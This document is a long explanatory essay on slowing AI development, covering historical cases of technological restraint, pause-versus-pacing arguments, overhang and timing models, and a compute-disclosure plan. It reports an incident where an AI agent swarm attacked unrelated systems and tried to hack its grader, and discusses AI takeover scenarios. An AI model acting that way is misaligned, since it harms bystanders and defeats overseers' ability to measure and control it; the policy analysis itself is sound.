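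Grace also disputes that restraint requires a world government. People avoid eating sand without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in public either, even people who find them beautiful, because it would look odd. She observes that countries with different cultures have become similarly cautious about many of the technologies on her list. If governments everywhere believed that advanced AI would probably kill their own people, avoiding it could be almost as easy as not eating sand. But a government that puts that risk at 5% and expects whoever wins the race to dominate the world would still be tempted to build it.

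Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). For centuries nobody built mechanised sawmills in England, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon. Nobody built the bomb that Edward Teller planned, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they started or considered. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

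Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies decide to hold back a technology. People remember the weapons that were built and the treaties that failed, but few hear about a weapon that nobody built. Those who do tend to assume it would never have worked, because otherwise governments would have raced to build it. As a result, the development of technology looks more inevitable than it was.

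However, this list has the same weakness that Matt Clancy found in Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions. It shows that restraint can happen but not how often, because nobody has counted all the technologies people were tempted to build. Some of the examples are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries could explain it just as well. Secrecy also makes restraint look more common than it is, since a country that breaks a ban without getting caught appears to be obeying it.

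### Who gave up something they wanted?

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

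Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, suggests why restraint could survive such incentives. Regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusing. Scientists also have a lot of influence while a field is young, though a taboo that depends on a few prestigious people can disappear quickly. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate researchers until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, one of the most influential of them, published a paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had increased more than twentyfold.

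Korzekwa's biggest doubt is about who would have received the money. A cooler planet might be worth trillions of dollars to humanity, but nobody could have charged everyone who benefited. AI companies can charge their customers, so they have more to lose by holding back.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues combined DNA from a tumour virus with bacterial DNA. They planned to insert the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned that this might endanger laboratory workers, and Berg put the experiment off.

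The technique, known as recombinant DNA, soon became much easier. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other, which might spread cancer, joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The group acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

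Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with safety rules. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, was among those who voted against the final document.

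The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines on 23 June 1976. They required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments, with airlocks and showers at the highest level. Some experiments also had to use bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. Canada and several western European countries adopted the guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

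The NIH could enforce the guidelines because scientists needed its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation, and the NIH restricted his funding for the next three years. Private companies did not depend on NIH money but followed the rules anyway. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) describes this compliance as voluntary, whereas the National Library of Medicine attributes it to pressure from federal agencies.

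The restrictions on recombinant DNA research ended because the feared accidents never happened. The NIH eased them in January 1979 and relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw them, estimates that the whole episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. His estimate appears in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time.

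The moratorium lasted seven months, and the scientists who accepted it expected to resume their work. They continued to forbid a few experiments afterward, but they wanted to avoid outside regulation and get back to their research. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, thinks their success with a short pause is probably weak evidence about whether they could have managed a complete, indefinite halt if the danger had looked worse.

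### Cloned and gene-edited babies

Human reproductive cloning, creating a baby with the same genes as an existing person, has looked feasible since Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, but there is still no confirmed case of it. Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways that the resulting child can pass on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none permitted it, as the Center for Genetics and Society reports.

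Scientists also tried to restrain their own use of CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes. *Trust in Science* compares their efforts to Asilomar, because in both cases informal discussions led to a published call for a ban on some uses of the technology, and then to a conference.

These efforts did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He needed only a small team, and most of the world found out about the experiment after the twins were born.

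Other scientists did not rush to copy him. China punished its own scientist, even though Grace thinks genetic engineering could make a country more competitive. But any such advantage would take decades to appear, and Barnett and colleagues give the same reason for the absence of human cloning. Parents who carry a genetic disease can also often have a clinic screen their embryos, so they lose little by forgoing genetic engineering.

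This restraint is now under pressure. In June, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. In September, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiled Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes outweigh the risks. Better tools will weaken the restraint if safety was the main reason for it.

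### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares countries' very different choices about nuclear power. France committed to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring it back, 94% of voters rejected the plan in a 2011 referendum, soon after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided to close its reactors in response to Fukushima and shut the last ones in April 2023.

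According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of Germany's nuclear reactors added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement power caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth $0.2 billion a year.

The United States never banned nuclear power, but reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts blames safety rules that became stricter and often changed during construction. It estimates that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Moving a fifth of the roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours Americans use each year from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save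 hardly any money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

It is unclear how much of the American case was restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) blames delays and cost overruns as well as persistent problems such as radioactive waste. According to AIER (2026), a free-market institute, subsidies introduced in 2005 led utilities to start four reactors, but they abandoned two and finished the others late and far over budget. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke (2026) says that some countries avoided rising costs, and he concludes that policy caused America's. China's nuclear output grew by almost 800% over two decades while America's stayed flat.

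Both explanations can be true. Builders usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they produce more of it, and Korzekwa argues that regulation and protest interrupted this learning around 1970. Nuclear power then stayed expensive, which gave utilities their own reason not to build it. AI Impacts is unsure whether anyone intended this result.

Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead, and France's use of nuclear power did not threaten Germany's survival. Allan Dafoe's theory predicts that competition will eventually force countries that reject a technology to adopt it, but competition over nuclear power was too weak to force them.

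### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 26 March 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 member states and note that there has been no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. But the treaty has no system for checking compliance, partly because biological weapons programmes are harder to identify than nuclear ones.

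The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of its two most powerful members, but it violated the convention for most of its first two decades by secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

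The countries that complied may not have given up much. Biological weapons act slowly, can infect the side that uses them, and add little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. The Soviet government cheated anyway, partly because it suspected the Americans were cheating too. Rivals in an AI pause could easily have the same suspicion.

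### How does AI compare?

AI offers its developers more than any of these technologies did, but building the most capable models requires facilities that are hard to hide. The entries for AI describe those models, and several of the other entries are rough judgments.

| Technology | Value forgone | Capable actors | Visibility of a breach | Length of restraint | What sustained or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
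| Recombinant DNA | Two or three years of progress at most | A small but growing number of laboratories | Low until publication | Seven-month moratorium, then strict rules until about 1980 | Grants and professional norms sustained it; evidence of safety ended it |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Unknown, probably small so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Low until a birth | Decades for cloning; one prominent breach of the editing norm, in 2018 | Laws, stigma and safety fears sustain it; better tools weaken it |
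| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year and many lives in some countries | Dozens of countries | Very high | Since 1990 in Italy; few new American reactors since the 1970s | Accidents, protest, regulation and cost sustain it; demand for electricity weakens it |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain, probably small for nuclear powers | Many countries | Very low | Since 1975, with a large Soviet violation | Stigma and limited military use sustain it; secrecy weakens it |
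| Frontier AI | Potentially trillions of dollars and military superiority | A few companies in two countries | High for large data centres, low for what runs on them | No lasting halt so far | Rivalry and profit work against it; fear of catastrophe could sustain it |

The most serious objection to using these cases as precedents is that AI is so valuable. Societies do sometimes hold back valuable technologies, such as geoengineering, which might be worth trillions. But the people who decide whether to build AI profit from it themselves, and soon. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, which makes it harder to win policymakers' support for strict rules than it was with nuclear power. AI companies also have products to sell at every stage of development, and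 Maas found that countries gave up technologies more easily when development was long and uncertain, with nothing profitable to sell along the way.

AI's military value makes restraint even harder. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, but the leaders, the United States and the Soviet Union, built tens of thousands. The countries that held back were mostly followers, some of them protected by a nuclear-armed ally, whereas an AI slowdown would have to restrain those in the lead.

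Software is also easier to copy than a reactor, as open-weight models show, but training a better model than the one copied still takes a great deal of compute. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and the largest data centres use about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. Korzekwa expected the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needed large facilities that outsiders could track, as the most advanced AI now does. But inspectors can recognise a reactor early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Algorithmic progress could also let smaller sites do the same training.

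Some technologies may have been held back more by cost than by deliberate restraint, so nuclear power in the United States is weaker evidence than the referendums against it in Italy. This objection applies less to recombinant DNA, because the scientists who stopped their research were eager to continue and had the means to do so.

Recombinant DNA is also the closest match for how concern about AI began, because in both fields leading researchers warned about their own work before anyone had been harmed. But a single public agency with no rival to beat paid for most of the biology, while AI companies raise their own money. Like AI, nuclear power needs large facilities, and its history suggests that one frightening accident can change policy within months. The Soviet weapons programme is the best example of how a treaty can fail when rivals cannot inspect each other.

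The norm against editing babies survived He Jiankui's experiment because the harm was limited to a few children. Likewise, people who fear nuclear waste would consider two power plants about twice as bad as one. Korzekwa points out that AI may be different, since a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. In that case, a ban that stopped every developer except one could still fail.

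## Does slowing down change where AI leads, or only when it arrives?

Suppose governments and companies slowed AI development, and a dangerous system arrived two years later as a result. If its makers had built it the same way and understood it no better, and nobody else had prepared for it, the delay would have changed only when the system arrived.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, says that safe development depends on progress on safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Restraint helps mostly through the other two, by giving researchers more time to make a system safe or to find out that it isn't.

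### What could people do with more time?

Suppose 12 months separate the first models worth studying from the first models able to cause a catastrophe, and safety researchers complete one unit of work a month. They finish 12 units in that time. If developers halve the pace at which capabilities advance, the researchers have 24 months and finish 24 units. But if safety work also slows to half speed, they still finish only 12.

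In general they finish 12 × *m*/*k* units, where *k* is the new pace of capabilities work divided by the old pace, and *m* is the same ratio for safety work. If capabilities work slows to half speed and safety work to three-quarters speed, the total is 18 units.

Safety work could easily slow down too, since researchers need new models to study and to use as assistants. A company that stopped training might also lose money and lay off its safety staff. To avoid this, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) for pauses in which a company moves its capabilities researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. If those moves raised the rate of safety work by half while capabilities ran at half speed, the total safety work would be 36 units, three times the original.

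Units of work are a crude measure because some research has to happen in order. When each result depends on the one before, researchers need more time, and hiring more people does little to help.

A slowdown helps laws and institutions in a simpler way, by giving them time to catch up, because a parliament doesn't have to slow down when an AI company does. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks AI is already moving too fast for institutions to keep up and compares pacing to flattening the curve of an epidemic. A slowdown would help studies like the large laboratory trial of biological risk that Anthropic supported. If a trial takes 18 months, delaying dangerous models from 12 months away to 24 would let it finish before they arrive. Lawmakers might also waste the extra time, especially if slower progress made AI seem less alarming. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via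 Compute Reallocation*, expect that a year's delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want people to spend the year setting up a more lasting policy.

In a post for AI Impacts, Katja Grace gives a reason to go slowly that would apply even if AI had no chance of killing everyone. The systems people build now will shape later ones, so the initial direction may affect where AI ends up. If the first AI at roughly human level were a brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, Grace would expect a quite different series of events than if it resembled GPT. People who want maximum speed are in effect asking for whichever future can be reached soonest, and Grace sees no particular reason to think it would be the best one.

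Even if AI development is path dependent, a slowdown changes its direction only if people use the extra time to try other designs, or if a rule slows some kinds of AI more than others, which is the differential development that Luke Drago recommends. If every company builds the same chatbot at half speed, that chatbot only arrives later. Some choices have already been made, since the general-purpose systems of 2026 grew out of language models and not brain emulations. Smaller choices remain, such as whether future models will still reason in text that people can read.

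### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for companies to improve their models more slowly. One of Amodei's two reasons for the change is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors.

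The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" scoring its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

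These reasons to be afraid don't show that extra time would help. Amodei thinks it would because researchers can learn much more from today's models than they could from those of 2023. When people called for a pause that year, he thought they had no good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

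In the 12-month example, a six-month pause in 2023 would have postponed both the first models worth studying and the first dangerous models by six months, so researchers would still have had 12 months between them. A slower pace that began in 2023 and continued would have lengthened that gap. Amodei's argument therefore counts much more against an early pause than against early pacing.

Those who wanted to start slowing down sooner have other replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that alignment takes work that has to happen in sequence. It also argues that nobody is close to knowing how to grow an AI that robustly cares about what its designers want, and that growing more AIs as early as possible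 doesn't solve that. If what's missing is basic theory, the years before 2023 were as good a time to work on it as any other.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI systems helping with safety research, and wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. If many years are needed, an earlier start would have helped, at least by giving governments longer to reach an agreement.

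Paul Christiano took a position between the two in 2023. He thought faster progress had probably been good for the world until about GPT-3 and probably bad since. He added that he might well change his mind if it turned out that really good safety work began only once researchers had systems in which they could study the risks directly.

Later events partly support Amodei. According to Lawrence Chan, none of the ambitious research programmes had a major success, while the improvised alignment of real models went better than Chan expected. But the models of 2023 were more informative than the comparison to bacteria suggests. Microsoft's Bing chatbot was already turning hostile to its users that February, and people might have learned more from it if new models had not arrived every few months. Amodei's "year or two" and Lifland's "many years" are also both judgments unsupported by any calculation.

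### Could delay cause a sudden jump?

The best-known technical objection to slowing down is that it could make AI more dangerous later. Grace listed this in 2022 among the opinions she kept hearing. The argument is that fast work on capabilities makes progress smoother, and that smoothness matters more than how long progress takes.

Slowing down could create an overhang. If a government banned large training runs while chips and better methods kept accumulating, capabilities could leap when the ban ended. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, opposes this argument but illustrates it with a numerical example. Capabilities could rise from 0 to 10 by one point per step, or stay at 0 for nine steps and gain all ten points in the last. Both paths take the same time, but researchers get to work with models at levels 7, 8 and 9 only on the smooth path.

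Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, worried that the larger the stockpile of spare chips and efficient methods when a misaligned AI appears, the more easily the AI could take over. An AI that needs a thousandth of the world's computing power to run can make many more copies of itself than one that needs most of it.

Christiano argued in 2023 that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress slower at first and then more abrupt once they noticed. In a later exchange he illustrated the idea with numbers. Research that makes AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because building chip factories and training researchers take time however impressive the models look. People lose a year now and get half a year back later. If time just before dangerous AI arrives is twice as valuable as time now, because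 researchers have better models to study and governments are more attentive, the gain offsets the loss. By the time of that exchange, Christiano did not think it fully did. He concluded that speeding AI up did less harm than it seemed to, and by the same logic slowing it down does less good.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that a pause would slow every part of AI development at once. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, chipmakers have less reason to build factories, and fewer people enter the field. Much of this work has to happen in order, so catching up after a pause could take nearly as long as the work would have taken without one. If the last stretch before superintelligence would have taken two years anyway, a pause leaves researchers less time with advanced models only if companies then get through that stretch in a year at most,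 which the essay describes as unlikely.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that using every available chip would keep progress smooth. In their supplement, If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an AI that takes a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run and is clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips. With those improvements, there could soon be a thousand smarter AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. There is a lot of room for such improvements, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Training can also take far more hardware than running the finished model, so a company can have an overhang of spare hardware the day training ends.

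Richard Ngo objects to how people have used the compute overhang argument. In his essay *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, he recalls that Sam Altman cited compute overhangs as a reason to speed up AI, "until it became more useful to start pushing for more GPU production instead". Yudkowsky and Soares tell the same story. Somebody who was really afraid of idle chips would want fewer of them. If spare chips are a reason to train bigger models, and bigger models are a reason to make more chips, each input becomes a reason to speed up the other. Altman's inconsistency doesn't make the argument false, but it suggests that people should ask anyone who uses it which input they would be willing to hold back.

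The argument that a slowdown leads to a sudden jump later is more convincing for some slowdowns than for others. Christiano thought it was especially unwise to hold back ideas like RLHF, because people can adopt them quickly once they want them. Chip factories take years to build, so limiting them would lead to a much smaller jump when the limits ended. The riskiest policy would be to ban large training runs while chips and methods kept improving, then lift the ban all at once.

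Such a policy would lead to a larger jump when it ended than it would have in 2023, because AI companies now have many paying customers and would keep buying chips to serve them. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2024, then after a two-year ban companies would be buying about six times as much computing power each year as when the ban began, and could use much of it for training. Even then, the jump would do net harm only if researchers lost more from having less time with the most advanced models than they gained from two extra years with the earlier ones.

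Pacing avoids much of this because companies keep training models and applying new methods, only more slowly. This is roughly why Leicht takes pacing seriously but considers it a blunder to halt AI development and resume in a worse position.

### What does waiting cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical conditions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing if it goes well. He therefore thinks that deciding whether to build it is like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

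Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and would live about 1,400 more years on average. If a launch kills everybody with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so even a 97% risk would be acceptable. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

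Bostrom then adds the option of waiting for a safer launch to the model. He assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year until the launch, while safety research gradually lowers the risk, *x*. Waiting a year therefore reduces a person's chance of living to see a successful launch by roughly 2.5% multiplied by the chance that a launch today would go well. If *x* is 20%, another year of waiting raises life expectancy only if it lowers *x* by more than about 1.9 percentage points, and if *x* is 50%, the threshold is about 1.2 points.

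Amodei's extra year or two would easily pass this test if he is right about how much it would achieve. Suppose the risk is 20% and two years of work halve it. Life expectancy then rises from 1,120 years to about 1,200. If the work cuts the risk only to 18%, life expectancy falls to about 1,094, and not waiting would have been better.

For most of the starting risks and rates of safety progress that Bostrom tries, the best delay is under ten years, and often zero when the risk is low. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting achieves little, unless the danger is so extreme that it is best never to launch. The best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, and shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

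In Bostrom's later models, the stage at which a delay happens matters more than the date AGI arrives. He expects safety progress to be fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, because they can then test the actual system. Progress stays fast for about another year and then slows. He therefore thinks it is often best to reach that stage quickly and pause there for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, he finds it worth accelerating development to get there.

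Bostrom and Amodei agree that safety research achieves more when researchers have better models to study, but they draw different conclusions about 2026. Amodei wants to slow development before AGI is built. Bostrom's plan is to pause afterward, which requires that whoever has the AGI can leave it undeployed for months while rivals catch up, and that it stays under control while people test it. Those are big assumptions after the Hugging Face incident, in which agents caused trouble before anyone had meant to release them. If nobody can count on a pause at the end, it makes sense to take the time earlier, even if each month of research achieves less.

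The model also counts only people who are alive now. In a footnote, Bostrom cites his 2003 work, which showed that very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction and future generations count too. Even among the living, the old and the seriously ill lose most by waiting, while a healthy child could wait decades. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, old enough that the model would make him impatient, but in *full speed ahead* he calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

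Besides delaying benefits, a slowdown could help the wrong developers. Shah expected restrictions to fall hardest on the companies that care about safety. For example, if the public demanded limits on companies that build AGI, the rules might bind those that admit to building it and have safety teams, while others avoided them by claiming to make only powerful tools. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes, where outsiders see less of it. China might also carry on alone. If a less careful developer took the lead in the 12-month example, the original deadline could return, and the researchers who understand the danger best would no longer be working on the most advanced models.

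Restrictions could also outlast their purpose. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that the apparatus needed to enforce it could push society towards totalitarianism. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on LessWrong, argues that AI might not recover from a pause because recent progress has come largely from soaring investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. On this view, a pause would frighten investors away, and AI would then advance only through the slow improvement of chips.

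The argument that a pause would make investors leave is almost the opposite of the overhang argument, which assumes that chips would pile up. If investors leave, nobody buys those chips, and if the chips do pile up, AI development will be easy to restart. A critic of pausing can believe that either might happen, but cannot add the two harms together.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace finds it hard to understand the fear that AI development, once paused, would never restart. She compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little.

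Each side can point to an example from another technology. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules on recombinant DNA within three years, but the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines lasted about three decades.

Making a restriction depend on evidence can keep it from lasting longer than it is needed. In another of Bostrom's models, the decision-maker starts with no idea whether the risk is 1%, 99% or something in between. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, a new test gives a pass or a fail. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures, which works better than any delay fixed in advance. But even the tests in this model can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and Anthropic has had similar trouble judging real AI models.

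## How could AI development be slowed in practice?

AI companies make progress with four inputs. Training compute produces the finished model, and experiment compute lets researchers test ideas on smaller models first. Human researchers think of the ideas and judge the results, and AI systems acting as researchers now do a growing share of this work. Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project argue that a measure slows development only if it reduces one of these inputs or makes developers use them less efficiently. For example, a rule against "neuralese", in which a model reasons in streams of numbers that people can't read, would reduce efficiency.

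Many safety rules do not by themselves slow AI development. A company that has to publish its safety plans, for example, can keep training at the same speed unless someone has the power to stop it based on those plans.

AI systems that do research are the newest input to AI development and probably the fastest-growing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic expects the pace to depend almost entirely on the supply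 of compute if AI takes over the research completely.

Training runs, experiments and AIs that do research all use the same chips, so anyone who can see what a company's chips are doing can see three of the four inputs to AI development. The fourth, human researchers, is harder to limit, because a government would have to tell people what they may think about.

### Counting compute, then moving it

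In November 2026 Larsen and Dean published a plan to slow AI development. Companies would first show how they use their compute, through "verified compute allocation disclosures", and then move much of it out of capabilities research.

A company begins by logging every job that runs on its chips. Larsen and Dean measure jobs in GPU-hours, converted to a common unit because some chips do far more in an hour than others. For a research job, the log records who owns it, which chips it used and when, and what code and data it used. If an AI agent started the job, the log also identifies the agent, so that an auditor can trace a chain of agents back to a person.

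Next, the company uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. A job counts as capabilities work if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This covers running experiments to improve algorithms, making or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running AI assistants for any of these.

The company then publishes its totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its likely error and short descriptions of about thirty randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work. An outside auditor checks the disclosure. Larsen and Dean want companies to include it in documents where false statements can be punished. They would start with the safety frameworks published under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

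The example company at first uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including a small amount for customer use that it later trains on. After the reallocation, it uses 20% for capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
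| Research with little effect on capabilities, such as some safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In this example, the company keeps all its chips running and sells most of the freed compute to customers. This costs the company less than a shutdown would, and it leaves the chips available for research if the limit ends.

The example's starting point is realistic for at least one company. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. These figures match the example only roughly, because they are in dollars rather than GPU-hours and the research includes safety work.

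*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine whether compute for safety should come from customers instead. A regulator in the model limits how much service customers lose and how late any capability may arrive. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers for safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Rules that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. But the model allows only a limited delay, so it can't show what a long slowdown would achieve. Larsen and Dean give customers more compute because their goal is delay.

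### How would companies cheat?

A cap on capabilities research gives companies a reason to label that research as something else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They make exceptions so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety and so that outsiders still have access to the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss research that speeds up AI. They worry little about activities that use hardly any compute, though that will be a mistake if somebody finds a large improvement that needs only small experiments.

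Larsen and Dean admit that the basic version of their plan could not stop companies with a strong motive to cheat. A company could do research on rented computers that it leaves out of the log, or mislabel research on its own chips. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company from keeping their data, so an auditor would have no transcripts of what those customers' agents were doing.

Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than its allowance. Independent estimates would help to catch anyone who hid much more than this. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates, with uncertainty ranges, of the total compute that five leading AI developers use. An estimate like this might reveal that a company had left a data centre out of its reports,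 but not that it had mislabelled an experiment.

### What would a 15% cap achieve?

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call the estimate rough, but simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. The cap cuts the example company's research compute from 66% of its total to 15%. If the company never bought another chip, a year's research would take 4.4 years. If its compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, the research it could otherwise have finished in the first year would take about 2.2 years, a delay of a little over fourteen months.

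This treats compute as the only bottleneck. Researchers who have less of it will choose their experiments more carefully, so the real delay could be shorter. It could also be longer, because with less research done, the AI systems helping with the next round of research would be weaker.

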